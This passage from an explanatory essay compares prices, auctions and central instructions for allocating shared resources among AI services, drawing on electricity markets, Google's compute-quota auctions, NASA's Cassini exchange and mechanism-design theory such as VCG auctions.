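Neither generator could have worked out the $80 from its own costs. In principle the nodes could find such prices by exchanging rounds of messages, but supply has to match demand from second to second, and lines can't be overloaded while the messages go back and forth. So the operator solves the problem itself, using a model of every line and everybody's offers, and sends out both prices and output instructions. It also keeps spare generators ready and leaves enough slack in the network to cope if a line fails. Generators receive separate payments for start-up costs, which a price per megawatt-hour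 may not cover.

Prices are still useful in a system this centralized. Texas replaced prices for large zones with prices at individual nodes in December 2010, and the economists Triolo and Wolak later estimated that the variable cost of running its fuel-burning plants fell by about 4 percent. A central operator ran the grid before and after the change, so their estimate concerns the value of more detailed prices and isn't evidence about whether a grid could run without an operator. Owners of power plants and factories can also use the prices to decide where to build, a decision the operator doesn't make for them.

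### Markets for computing time

Spawn, which Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992, sold slices of time on idle workstations, putting into practice some of what *Markets and Computation* had proposed. Programs submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. A program could pass some of its money to the smaller programs it started. Each workstation could run its own auction, so there was no central price. People still had to decide how much money each program received.

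In 1993 Michael Wellman proposed market-oriented programming, in which a programmer solves an allocation problem by writing an artificial economy and computing its equilibrium. His software, WALRAS, had a separate auction for each good. Agents told each auction how much they would buy or sell at different prices, and revised these offers as the prices of other goods changed. One application was moving cargo over a congested network. In the first version, shippers considered only their own costs and overused busy routes, because the congestion they caused for others had no price. Wellman then kept the same mechanism but added carriers that charged for the extra congestion each shipment caused, and the economy reached the efficient plan.

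Google tried a market on a much larger scale. It auctioned quotas, which are long-term rights to use processors, memory and disk in particular clusters of machines (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009, *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*). Engineering teams received budgets in an internal currency and could buy quotas from the company, sell them back or trade them with one another.

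A bid listed one or more acceptable bundles and the most the team would pay for any one of them. A team might want 100 processors, with matching memory and disk, in either cluster A or cluster B. A small program acting for the team chose the cheaper bundle at the current prices, or nothing if both cost more than the maximum. The auctioneer then raised the price of each resource in excess demand, and the programs chose again. Each increase was proportional to the excess demand, up to a fixed cap that stopped prices from jumping too far in early rounds. Unlike the coordinator's price in dual decomposition, these prices never fell during an auction.

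Google also influenced the starting prices by multiplying the cost of each resource by a factor that was above 1 in crowded clusters and at most 1 in underused ones. With around 100 bidders and 100 resources, an unoptimized Python program found the final prices in a few minutes. Each team knew its own needs, but the computation was centralized in one program that had every bid.

By the time they wrote their paper, Stokely and colleagues had run six auctions over several months. Most bids were for resources in underused clusters and most offers came from crowded ones, as Google had intended. Some large teams sold their places in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because reworking their software would have cost more. A central planner would have struggled to find out how much moving would cost each team, since every team has a reason to insist that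 it can't move.

The paper's bidding figures are harder to interpret. They measure the gap between what winners offered and what they paid, as a percentage of the payment. Over the last three auctions, the median gap fell from 0.92 percent to 0.25 percent and then to 0.09 percent, while the share of trades that went through was 58.9, 88.2 and 50 percent. Teams had clearly learned to predict prices, but they could see provisional prices while bidding was open, so a bid close to the final price is weak evidence of what the resource was worth to them. The paper also reports significant improvements in overall utilization, but it has no comparison group, and Google's choice of starting prices alone could have produced part of the change.

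The method also had mathematical limits. It searched for prices at which demand didn't exceed supply, without trying to find the most valuable allocation. The auction was guaranteed to end if every participant was purely a buyer or purely a seller. But if some teams wanted to sell one resource to buy another, prices could rise for ever, as small examples show, although Stokely and colleagues thought such cases unlikely in practice.

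Other projects had a mixed record. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, observed that such projects recurred every few years but the idea never caught on. AuYoung and colleagues (2007), in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, ran two auctions, one for PlanetLab, a shared network of research computers, and one, called Mirage, for a large collection of sensors. Some users could not or would not accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price. The designers also taxed savings of the artificial currency to address problems in how users held and spent it. Chaki Ng's thesis, *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems*, reports strategic bidding in Mirage.

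Commercial cloud computing has since made it normal to pay for processors, mostly at prices the seller posts. Amazon began selling spare capacity at fluctuating prices in 2009 and asked customers to bid for it. In 2017 it switched to prices that it adjusts gradually, and customers no longer needed to bid. Google's 2015 description of Borg, the system that assigns jobs to its machines, still mentions quotas whose prices differ between data centres, but a separate scheduler decides which machine runs which job. Both companies kept prices, but bidding became less important. This fits the complaint from AuYoung's users, who wanted to know in advance what they would get.

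### The Cassini exchange

NASA's Cassini spacecraft, launched towards Saturn in 1997, had strict limits on mass, power, data rate and money. A project manager would normally keep some of each in reserve for instrument teams in difficulty. Robin Hanson, who managed the Cassini market as a doctoral student, wrote in a 1999 mailing-list message that this reserve goes at the last minute to whichever teams show they are most desperate, so careful teams lose out. Wessen and Porter, in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, add that teams ask for too much at the start because they expect the manager to cut their requests.

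Cassini's managers gave out the reserves at the beginning instead. In *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*, Matson (2011), the mission's project scientist, says each lead scientist received a share of a margin of about 15 percent, divided into dollars for each year, kilograms, watts and data rate. According to Matson, any instrument delivered on time and within its resources was guaranteed to fly. A team that ran short had to trade. Unused mass would be worthless after launch, so a team with some to spare had reason to sell it. A team with money it didn't need yet could lend it at interest.

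The teams traded with each other without an auctioneer or a single list of prices, so the price of a kilogram was whatever another team would accept for it. A builder might give mass to a second team, which paid dollars to a third, which gave power to the first. Software and a human broker helped the teams find such chains. In *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994) had tested possible rules in laboratory experiments and found that the results depended on the rules.

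Wessen and Porter report that costs stayed within 1 percent of the initial estimates and that the instruments' mass fell by 7 percent. Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2011), in *Optimization of Space System Development Resources*, give a cost increase of 0.9 percent and the same fall in mass. They compare this with eight science missions from the 1980s, which on average exceeded their cost allocations by 121 percent and their mass allocations by 24 percent. Matson counts 18 participating instruments, Wessen and Porter 12, and Kosmann and colleagues 11. Part of the difference is probably the six instruments on Huygens, the European probe that Cassini carried.

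Trading was only one of many changes that might explain the striking contrast with earlier missions. *Causes and Impacts of Cutbacks to NASA's Outer Solar System Exploration Missions* (1993), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes several others that began at about the same time. The project moved its engineers closer together, tracked work weekly and made more use of fixed-price contracts. NASA had also just redesigned the spacecraft to make it cheaper. *On the Restructured Cassini Mission* (Lanzerotti and Burns, 1992) lists larger design margins among the aims of the redesign and notes a modest reduction in what the instruments could do. Instruments that do less are easier to build, so they are less likely to exceed their budgets.

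The teams had also seen NASA cancel an instrument as its estimated cost rose. The device, which was to probe a comet's nucleus on Cassini's sister mission, was first estimated at $22 million. NASA cancelled it when the estimate passed $100 million, and later cancelled the whole mission. Even if few teams traded, believing that NASA would not rescue them may have restrained their costs.

The fall in mass could partly depend on the baseline used to measure it. If a team expects its instrument to weigh 100 kilograms, receives an allowance of 115 and delivers it at 107, the instrument is 7 percent heavier than expected but 7 percent lighter than its allowance. Wessen and Porter measure the fall from the investigators' original proposals, which would avoid this problem if those proposals contained no margin.

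In a 2013 article, Kosmann and colleagues compared 26 sets of instruments developed under ordinary management with the only two developed under barter, which were for Cassini and for Terra, an Earth-observing satellite. Costs grew by an average of 73.77 percent under ordinary management and fell by an average of 1.55 percent under barter. In 300 simulated developments with barter, costs fell by an average of 3.365 percent, but the simulations add little independent evidence because the researchers validated their model against Cassini. Two missions are also a small sample, and their managers chose to try the method. Other NASA managers considered markets and decided against them, including for payloads on the space station and for time on the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft.

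Trading may well have helped, because it let teams use reserves they would otherwise have hidden. The evidence isn't enough to separate that benefit from the effects of fixed allocations, a simpler spacecraft and the threat of cancellation.

### How much of a centre each system keeps

| System | What has a price | Who sets the price | What a participant can observe | What remains central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
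| Internet | Space on links | Each link, through loss, delay or marks | Congestion on its own route | Published standards |
| Electricity | Power at each node | The grid operator | Its own costs and the published prices | The network model, safety limits and output instructions |
| Google's auction | Processors, memory and disk by cluster | One program that has all the bids | Its own needs and the provisional prices | Budgets, starting prices and the auction itself |
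| Cassini | Mass, power, data rate and money | The teams, trade by trade | Its own instrument and the posted offers | First allocations, engineering rules and vetoes |

Only the Internet comes close to having no centre, and it can do so partly because mistakes do little harm. A sender that overshoots loses some packets and sends them again. An overloaded power line can cause a blackout, so the grid has an operator that is almost an integrator for the network, though it doesn't run the power plants. On Cassini, a trade that suited two teams could have spoiled the work of a third. GAO records that no trade could violate the specifications for how parts of the spacecraft fitted together, and Matson records that three senior managers could veto any trade.

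In all four systems, people could measure the traded good, so they could settle a dispute over kilograms with a scale or one over megawatt-hours with a meter. The limits, such as a rocket's lifting power or a link's capacity, were also known before trading began or could be measured during it. Somebody also maintained the rules, if only by writing the software that most senders use.

AI services that share processor time or a budget are in much the same position. This is not true of a planning service that sells thoroughness to a coding service, because they have no way to measure thoroughness. Cassini's managers had a similar difficulty with scientific quality. They let the teams trade mass and power, but let the scientists who built each instrument judge what made it good.

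## When do prices fail and instructions work better?

A price could divide the 12 units of compute because each service could take slightly more or less. Many jobs don't allow that. A model that needs 80 gigabytes of memory won't run on 70, and half a security audit may be worth nothing. When jobs are all or nothing, there may be no price that leads to the best plan.

### Three jobs and ten units

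Suppose 10 units of compute are available and three services have one job each. Job A needs 6 units and is worth 60, job B needs 6 units and is worth 54, and job C needs 4 units and is worth 20. A and B together need 12 units, so the best plan is to run A and C, for a total value of 80.

Each service runs its job if the job is worth more than the compute costs.

| Price per unit | Jobs that run | Units requested |
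|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | A, B, C | 16 |
| Between 5 and 9 | A, B | 12 |
| Between 9 and 10 | A | 6 |
| Above 10 | None | 0 |

C runs only if the price is at most 5, and B stays out only if it is at least 9, so no price results in A and C running without B. A coordinator that followed the usual rule would raise the price when A and B requested 12 units and lower it when A alone requested 6, so the price would move back and forth across 9 indefinitely. Everett's result still holds at every price, since A and B are the best use of 12 units and A alone is the best use of 6. But only 10 units are available, so A and B can't both run, and running A alone leaves unused the 4 units that C needs.

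The dual function shows how much the prices miss:

g(λ) = max(0, 60 − 6λ) + max(0, 54 − 6λ) + max(0, 20 − 4λ) + 10λ

The dual function's lowest value is 96, at a price of 9. The best plan is worth 80, so the duality gap is 16. The services could gain 96 if B could do two thirds of its job for two thirds of its value, since 60 + 36 = 96. An auction that takes bids for whole jobs can find the best plan, A and C, because the auctioneer compares combinations instead of adjusting a price.

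### Why large numbers help

The gap matters less as the number of jobs grows. The next table multiplies everything in the example, including the capacity, by the same number.

| Copies of each job | Capacity | Lowest ceiling | Best plan | Gap | Gap as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 96 | 80 | 16 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 192 | 174 | 18 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 30 | 288 | 288 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40 | 384 | 368 | 16 | 4.2% |
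| 100 | 1,000 | 9,600 | 9,584 | 16 | 0.2% |

With three copies the gap disappears, because three A jobs and two B jobs use exactly 30 units. A price of 9 supports this plan, but at that price each B job does equally well by running or waiting, so something other than the price must determine which of the three B jobs waits.

The gap never exceeds 18, however many copies there are. The general reason is a theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman, which the economist Ross Starr published in 1969 in a study of markets with indivisible goods and similar complications. The theorem implies that if any job could run in part, some optimal plan would have only a few partial jobs, roughly one for each shared limit, and would run every other job completely or not at all. The example has one limit and one partial job, B. Rounding off a few partial jobs loses a limited amount of value, no matter how many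 whole jobs the plan includes.

*Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) reviews the resulting bound on the duality gap. The bound depends on the number of shared limits and on how far the individual jobs are from being divisible, but not on the number of jobs. The proof shows that a good plan exists but not how to construct it. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) tightens an older version of the bound, in which the gap is at most min(m + 1, n)·ρ. Here m is the number of limits, n is the number of services and ρ measures how far one service departs from convexity.

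The bound is reassuring for a data centre with thousands of small jobs and a handful of shared resources. It is of little use for a software project in which five large services share compute, memory, money, a deadline and a reviewer's time, because there are as many limits as services. As a system grows, the gap's share of the total tends to zero, but the gap itself usually doesn't. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) proves the stronger result that the departure from convexity itself tends to zero, but only for smooth problems. All-or-nothing jobs aren't smooth, and in the table the gap is back at 16 with 100 copies.

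### How electricity markets fill the gap

Power plants are indivisible in a similar way. Many must pay to start up before they produce anything, and can't run below a minimum output. *Does Financial Trading Smooth Non-Convex Markets?* (Stevens, Cramton and Toniotti, 2026) gives a simple example. A plant offers 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each, all or nothing. One customer will pay a high price for 90 of them, and another will take the remaining 10 at up to $20 each. The most valuable plan is to run the plant and supply both customers. But the plant loses money at any price below $30, and the second customer loses money at any price above $20.

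The operator can set the price at $20 and pay the plant an extra $1,000 to cover its loss. American grid operators call such side payments uplift. They make the plan acceptable to the plant, but anyone who looks only at the price misses part of the plan's cost. Stevens and colleagues add that side payments can invite gaming and give investors poor guidance about where a new plant would be profitable.

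The same remedy works for jobs A, B and C. At a price of 9, C would pay 36 for compute that is worth only 20 to it, so it needs a side payment of 16 to run. At a price of 5, C would run willingly, but B could gain 24 by running too and would need that much to stay out. The smallest possible total of side payments is 16, the same as the duality gap. *Copositive Characterizations of Convex Hull Pricing* (2026) defines convex hull pricing as the uniform price that minimizes total side payments, or uplift. William Hogan and Brendan Ring introduced the method, and Paul Gribik, Hogan and Susan Pope later formalized it. Some side payments may still remain, as *Pricing Short-Circuit Current via a Primal-Dual Formulation for Preserving Integrality Constraints* (2025) points out, and somebody has to decide who pays for them.

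Exact convex hull prices are hard to compute for a large grid over many hours. *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) describes a common approximation that treats each plant as if it could be partly switched on. *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026) describes convex hull pricing as widely used in the United States, but PJM's version is narrow. Since September 2021, PJM has let start-up costs influence the price only for plants that can start within an hour and have a minimum run time of an hour or less. Stevens and colleagues report that this has had almost no effect on day-ahead prices and a moderate effect on real-time prices.

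Uplift is usually a small part of the cost of electricity, but it can rise suddenly. Between 2018 and 2021, the side payments that Stevens and colleagues attribute to indivisibility averaged $7.9 million a month in PJM. Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's market, reports total uplift of $269.8 million in 2024 and $764.8 million in 2025 in its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives $1,277 million for the first seven months of 2026, or 2.3 percent of the total cost of wholesale power. About two thirds of that came in January, the month of Winter Storm Fern, when uplift reached 5.7 percent of the total cost of wholesale power. Monitoring Analytics' totals include payments for reliability and other purposes, so they overstate the cost of indivisibility.

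When a power line is full and no generator can relieve it at any price, PJM may let the flow exceed the limit. A rule then sets the line's shadow price, normally at $2,000 per megawatt-hour in real time. In the first half of 2026, these penalty prices accounted for $14.75 of an average electricity price of $72.54, so about a fifth of the average price came from a value that officials had chosen. Much of the dispute is about when the penalty prices should apply. PJM often triggers them by entering lower line limits in its software, and Monitoring Analytics considers about 94 percent of those cases incorrect.

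### Filling the space with divisible work

Divisible work can also reduce the gap. Suppose a fourth service does background indexing. It gains 8 from each unit of compute and can use any amount. The best plan is now to run A and give the other 4 units to indexing, for a total of 92. The lowest ceiling is still 96, so the gap falls from 16 to 4.

Financial traders have a comparable effect in electricity markets. They buy or sell any quantity a day ahead, often at close to the market-clearing price, and reverse the trade at the real-time price. In the model of Stevens and colleagues, they also lead the operator to start more of the slow, cheap plants in advance, so it needs fewer expensive ones at short notice. The operator still starts fewer slow plants than it would under the best plan, because the traders respond to prices, which leave out the fast plants' start-up costs.

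In November 2020, PJM began charging a fee on the most common kind of financial trade. Average trading volume fell from about 25 to 14 gigawatt-hours per hour. Stevens and colleagues estimate that real-time side payments rose by $135,000 a day, or about 80 percent. They adjusted for fuel prices, demand, congestion and plant outages, but they compared a single market before and after the fee, so other changes at about the same time could have affected the result.

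### Right prices and unusable answers

Even an exactly correct price can leave ties, whether or not the work is divisible. If the three B services run identical software, for instance, they may all break the tie at a price of 9 the same way. Then either all three run and total use is 36 units, or none runs and it is 18, so the services never carry out the plan that uses 30. Services built on copies of one language model could easily behave like this.

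In *Multiple Approximate-Response Agents (MARA)*, Parshakova, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose asking each service for several answers instead of one. Each answer must be close to the service's best at the current price, for instance within 10 percent. The coordinator then solves a small optimization problem to find the mixture of answers that comes closest to meeting the shared limits. The services can compute their answers in parallel, so the extra computation needn't take extra time.

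In one of their tests, with 100 services and 50 resources, the method found a workable plan within 1.2 percent of the optimum after 25 price changes. The services' ordinary single answers still broke the limits after 95 changes, by a relative measure of 16.7 percent. Another test matched 200 projects to 50 teams and allowed fractions of a project. There, the method found a workable plan within 4.4 percent of the optimum after 15 changes. The only workable plan from the ordinary answers was the one they started with, which was far from optimal.

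Results depended on how the services produced their alternative answers. A service can either search directly for different answers that are nearly as good as its best, or solve its usual problem at several slightly altered prices, which requires no change to the service. When Parshakova and colleagues combined the altered prices with the simple price rule described earlier, they found no workable plan within 100 rounds in two of the four kinds of problem they tried.

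These tests all allowed mixtures, but a coordinator can't mix "run" and "wait" for an indivisible job. For that case, Parshakova and colleagues suggest an integer program, which picks exactly one answer from each service's list. They describe the method and a shortcut for large problems but report no tests of it. With three copies of each job, the integer program would work well, because each B service would offer both answers and the coordinator would pick two to run. With one copy of each, C would have to offer to run at a loss of 16, which isn't close to its best answer at a price of 9.

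The coordinator also learns more than total demand, because every service sends it a list of possible demands. It finishes by issuing an instruction.

### Prices that never settle

In all the examples so far, a service's wealth had no effect on what it would buy. If services earn their budgets by selling resources to each other, a price change makes some richer and others poorer, and the price may never settle even when every resource is divisible. In 1960, the economist Herbert Scarf constructed economies where this happens.

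In one of them, translated into computing terms, each of three owners has one unit of a different resource. The first has compute and needs equal amounts of compute and memory. The second has memory and needs equal amounts of memory and bandwidth. The third has bandwidth and needs equal amounts of bandwidth and compute. If all prices are equal, each owner sells half a unit and buys half a unit, so supply matches demand.

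Now suppose compute costs 2 and the others cost 1. The first owner can sell its compute for 2, and a unit of compute plus a unit of memory costs 3, so it buys two thirds of a unit of each. By the same calculation, the second owner buys half a unit each of memory and bandwidth, and the third buys a third of a unit each of bandwidth and compute. Total demand is 1 for compute, 7/6 for memory and 5/6 for bandwidth, so the price of memory rises and the price of bandwidth falls.

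If each price keeps changing smoothly in proportion to excess demand, the product of the three prices stays at 2 and the sum of their squares stays at 6. Equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the three prices can never become equal. Instead they cycle. Memory comes to cost 2 while the others cost 1, then bandwidth does, and then compute does again.

Dual decomposition avoids this because its services measure their gains in a common unit that doesn't depend on the price, so each sufficiently small price change lowers the dual function. Scarf's economy has no such function. It would have one if the three owners had fixed money budgets, and suitable price adjustments could then find an equilibrium. Kenneth Arrow, H. D. Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that prices also settle if a rise in one price always increases demand for the other goods. That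 condition is natural for two rival processors but fails for compute and memory when a job needs both.

A cycle proves only that one procedure fails. Scarf later found a method that always reaches an approximate equilibrium, though it may take very long. Computer scientists have since shown that the problem itself can be hard. In 2006 Bruno Codenotti, Amin Saberi, Kasturi Varadarajan and Yinyu Ye showed that economies in which buyers need goods in fixed proportions can encode two-player games, so an algorithm that quickly found an equilibrium in every such economy would also quickly solve the games. Other researchers had already shown that solving such games is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though the standard methods may follow an extremely long path to it. In 2009 Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng extended the hardness result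 to markets in which each buyer's gains from different goods add up.

These theorems concern the worst case, and many markets are much easier, as Google's auction of computing quotas was. A designer of AI services can stay within the easy cases by giving each service a budget from outside the market that doesn't depend on what the service sells, but somebody then has to set those budgets.

### When the parts have to match

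For some decisions, agreement matters far more than which option the services agree on. In their 1992 textbook *Economics, Organization and Management*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts said a decision has "design attributes" if people know in advance how its parts should fit together, and if a poor fit does more harm than a slightly wrong choice of the whole pattern. Sending ambulances to emergencies is an example. Sending the second-nearest ambulance loses a little time, but if two ambulances go to one accident and none to another, someone could die.

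The same problem arises when two services exchange data. Suppose a planning service and a coding service can each use format X or format Y, and the job is worth 100 if they use the same format and nothing otherwise. X costs the planning service 1 and the coding service 3. Y costs the planning service 4 and the coding service 1. Using X for both is best, at a total cost of 4, but using Y for both costs only 5.

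A price can produce this agreement. The planning service pays ν if it uses X, and the coding service receives ν if it uses X. The planning service chooses X if ν is below 3, and the coding service chooses X if ν is above 2, so any price between 2 and 3 works. But at a price of 1.9, the planning service chooses X, the coding service chooses Y, and the job is worthless. A coordinator that searches for the right price by trial and error can cause such mismatches along the way. Instructing both services to use Y, without knowing anything about costs, would lose only 1.

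NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 after a mismatch of this kind. One team's software reported thruster impulses in pound-force seconds, and the navigation software expected newton-seconds. Either unit would have worked if both programs had used it. Language models can often convert one file format to another, so a mismatch that is easy to detect may now be easy to fix. A difference in units or definitions that causes no error message is still dangerous because the receiving service can't tell that a conversion is needed.

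A published standard can serve as the instruction, without an integrator, if every service follows it. The rules that computers use to send data over the Internet work this way. The people who write the standard need to know that the services must match, but they don't need to know each service's costs.

### Setting a price or setting an amount

When a decision has no exact target, the choice between a price and an instruction depends on which mistakes cost more. Martin Weitzman analysed this in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose a coordinator must settle how much testing a service will do before the cost of testing is certain. It can order a fixed amount, or it can offer a payment per unit and let the service decide once it has learned its cost. Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of the price:

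Δ = σ²·(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise in marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with the amount of testing. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes with the amount of testing, and it is negative because each additional test is worth less than the last. On average, a price does better when Δ is positive and a fixed amount does better when Δ is negative.

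Suppose C″ is 1 and marginal cost is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than expected, so σ² is 1. With a price, the service does one unit less testing when marginal cost is high and one unit more when it is low. This adjustment saves 0.5 on average. But one unit less testing loses more benefit than one unit more adds, so the variation reduces the benefit by |B″|/2 on average.

If B″ is −4, the variation reduces the benefit by 2, so Δ is −1.5 and a fixed amount is better. This might describe security tests before a release, where too few tests let serious faults through and extra ones add little. If B″ is −0.25, the variation reduces the benefit by 0.125, so Δ is +0.375 and a price is better. An example might be a long literature search in which each extra hour is worth nearly as much as the last.

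Using many services can favour prices, provided their cost surprises are independent and so partly cancel. Suppose four such services contribute to the same total, and B″ for that total is −0.25. With independent surprises, the advantage of a price is 1.5. If the four are copies of one model and the same task is unexpectedly hard for all of them, total output swings four times as far as one service's output would, and the advantage falls to zero.

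Weitzman's comparison assumes that the coordinator announces a price or an amount once and can't revise it. Dual decomposition allows the price to be revised, but only before the work starts. A service that discovers halfway through a job that the code is much worse than expected can't restart the pricing rounds. Coordinators can also combine prices and instructions, for example by requiring a minimum number of security tests and paying a set price for each extra one.

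### Why firms give orders

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist if prices coordinate production so well. He answered that using prices is costly, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A single employment contract replaces many of these contracts. The employee agrees to follow directions within limits, and the employer decides the details later, when it is clearer what needs doing.

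Instructions also have costs. As a firm grows, its managers find it harder to put every resource to its best use. Coase argued that a firm will expand until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market or in another firm. The firm's boundary therefore depends on the relative costs of bargaining and management, and it moves when technology changes either cost.

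Software can compare a thousand posted prices almost instantly, which makes markets cheaper to use. But if two language models negotiate over each task, the negotiation uses compute, and the buyer still has to check what it receives. If it costs five cents to negotiate a two-cent task, the negotiation isn't worthwhile. For small, repeated tasks within one company, a standing instruction will often be cheaper than a market, even if a market would allocate the work slightly better.

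The BBC's internal market raised these costs. Under Producer Choice, which John Birt introduced in 1993, programme makers held budgets and could buy services inside or outside the corporation. Internal departments had to recover their costs from what they charged. Some producers found it cheaper to buy a recording from a shop than to borrow it from the BBC's library. The anthropologist Georgina Born, who did fieldwork at the BBC in those years, described how much effort went into accounting and negotiation. Birt's successor, Greg Dyke, cut the internal market back. Producer Choice did, however, expose facilities that the BBC was paying for and barely using.

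The library's problem was partly indivisibility. Suppose a library costs £150,000 a year to run and lends 10,000 recordings, and each extra loan costs almost nothing. To cover its costs, it must charge £15 a loan. If a shop sells the same recordings for £12, each producer saves money by going to the shop, although the corporation as a whole now pays for both the recording and the library. If half the borrowers leave, the charge has to rise to £30, and more borrowers leave. A shared search index or a specially trained model could fail in the same way if every AI service that used it had to pay a share of its fixed cost.

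A near-zero charge would keep the borrowers, but the library would then need money from a central budget. Somebody would have to decide whether the library was worth £150,000 a year, and the revenue from nearly free loans would be almost no help in deciding.

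## Can an auction get honest information from the services?

A service's response to a posted price shows only how much it would buy at that price. An auction can collect more information, such as the value of a whole job or the most that each producer would pay to keep a library open. The answers are useful only if they are honest, and a service with its own owner may do better by lying.

Services that get compute for free have reason to exaggerate their needs, but if they pay for it, a large buyer can gain by pretending to need less. At the price of 4 that divided the 12 units, service 1 bought 6 units and had 18 of its gain left after paying. Suppose it answers every price as if its a were 7.75 instead of 10. The price then settles at 3.25, and service 1 buys 4.5 units and has 20.25 left. The total gain of the three services falls from 76 to about 74.3. One service among hundreds would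 gain little from this lie because it would barely move the price, but one among a handful can move the price enough to profit.

### Paying the second-highest bid

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey showed that bidders for a single item have no incentive to lie if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Spawn and *Incentive Engineering* later used this rule for processor time.

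Suppose a slot of processor time is worth 10 to a service. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins the slot for 7, so bidding 8 instead of 10 saves nothing. If the highest rival bid is 9, a bid of 8 loses a slot that would have brought a gain of 1. If the highest rival bid is 12, the service can win only by bidding above 12, and would then lose 2. Bidding 10 does at least as well as any other bid whatever the rivals bid, so the service doesn't have to guess their bids.

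In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an honest bidder never gains anything. Bidders therefore shade their bids, bidding less than the item is worth to them. How much they shade depends on the competition. Suppose there are three bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of its value. Equilibrium means that no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy.

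### Three jobs and ten units again

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended Vickrey's idea to choices that affect many parties. Under the resulting Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, the auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest total value and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders.

The three jobs that no uniform price could fit into 10 units of compute were A (6 units, worth 60), B (6 units, worth 54) and C (4 units, worth 20). If the bids are honest, A and C win the auction.

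| Job | Best total for the others without it | What the others get with it | Payment | Gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 (B and C) | 20 (C) | 54 | 6 |
| B | 80 (A and C) | 80 (A and C) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 (A) | 60 (A) | 0 | 20 |

A pays 54, or 9 per unit, because it keeps B from running. C pays nothing for its 4 units because A and B don't fit together even without C, so no other service could use those units.

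None of the services gains by lying. If B bids 61, B and C win with a total of 81, but B would pay 60 for a job worth 54 to it. If A bids 50, it loses to B and gives up a gain of 6. If A bids 55, it still wins and still pays 54. In general, a service's gain after paying is its own value plus what the others get, minus what the others would have got without it. The service can't influence the last amount. If it bids honestly, the auctioneer maximizes the sum of the first two, so the service can't do better by lying.

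### An integrator in the form of a computation

The coordinator in dual decomposition needed only total demand, but a VCG auctioneer has to collect every bid and then find the best compatible set of bids, which is called the winner determination problem. This makes the auctioneer a kind of integrator, though it needs much less information than an orchestrator. It compares the amounts bid for bundles of resources, and needs no information about how a service would do its job or why the job is worth 60.

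The computation can be hard. Three jobs have eight possible combinations, but thirty jobs have more than a billion. Good algorithms skip most combinations, but no known algorithm is fast in every case when bids cover bundles of different items. The auctioneer also has to solve the problem again for each winner, leaving out that winner's bids, to work out the payments.

Using a shortcut to choose the winners can remove the incentive to bid honestly. Suppose 10 units are for sale, job D needs 6 units and is worth 60, and job E needs all 10 and is worth 90. An auctioneer that accepts jobs in order of value per unit picks D, although E is worth more. If it then applies the VCG payment formula using the same shortcut, D's bidder must pay 90 for a job worth 60, and would do better to bid low and lose.

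Some problems have enough structure to avoid this difficulty. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a VCG auction to assign users' requests to language-model agents. A central hub predicts the quality, delay and cost of every pairing. Each request goes to at most one agent and each agent has a fixed capacity, so a standard network-flow algorithm can quickly find the optimal assignment. In simulations, the system cut average service cost by 35 percent compared with other routing methods. Honest bidding may have contributed little to that saving, because the system also sends conversations back to agents that have already processed the earlier text. The design assumes that the hub can measure the agents' costs, so only the clients can lie.

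### How much information a bid must contain

With 10 different items for sale, a bidder could have a separate value for each of 1,023 bundles. With 30 items, there are 1,073,741,823 bundles. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* (2006) that if bidders' values can follow any pattern, the worst-case communication needed to find the best allocation grows exponentially with the number of items, whatever procedure is used.

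In the difficult cases, two bidders are dividing an even number of items. Any bundle with fewer than half the items is worth 0 to either bidder, and any bundle with more than half is worth 1. A bundle with exactly half may be worth 0 or 1, with no pattern. To find out whether some division is worth 1 to both bidders, they may in effect have to compare values for every half-sized bundle. With 30 items, there are about 155 million such bundles. Nisan and Segal also proved that just doing better than selling everything together to the highest bidder can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

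Their bound covers every procedure, including one in which an integrator questions the services, so it gives no reason to prefer an integrator that starts out knowing nothing about the services' values. The bound matters much less when the items are identical, because a service bidding for up to 10 interchangeable units of compute needs to report only 10 values. Bidders for different items can list just the few bundles they care about, as Google's teams did, but they may leave out one that would have improved the plan.

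### When both sides can refuse

Under VCG, the auctioneer may also have to pay out more than it takes in when one service sells to another. This problem didn't arise in the example, where the auctioneer already had the compute and collected 54.

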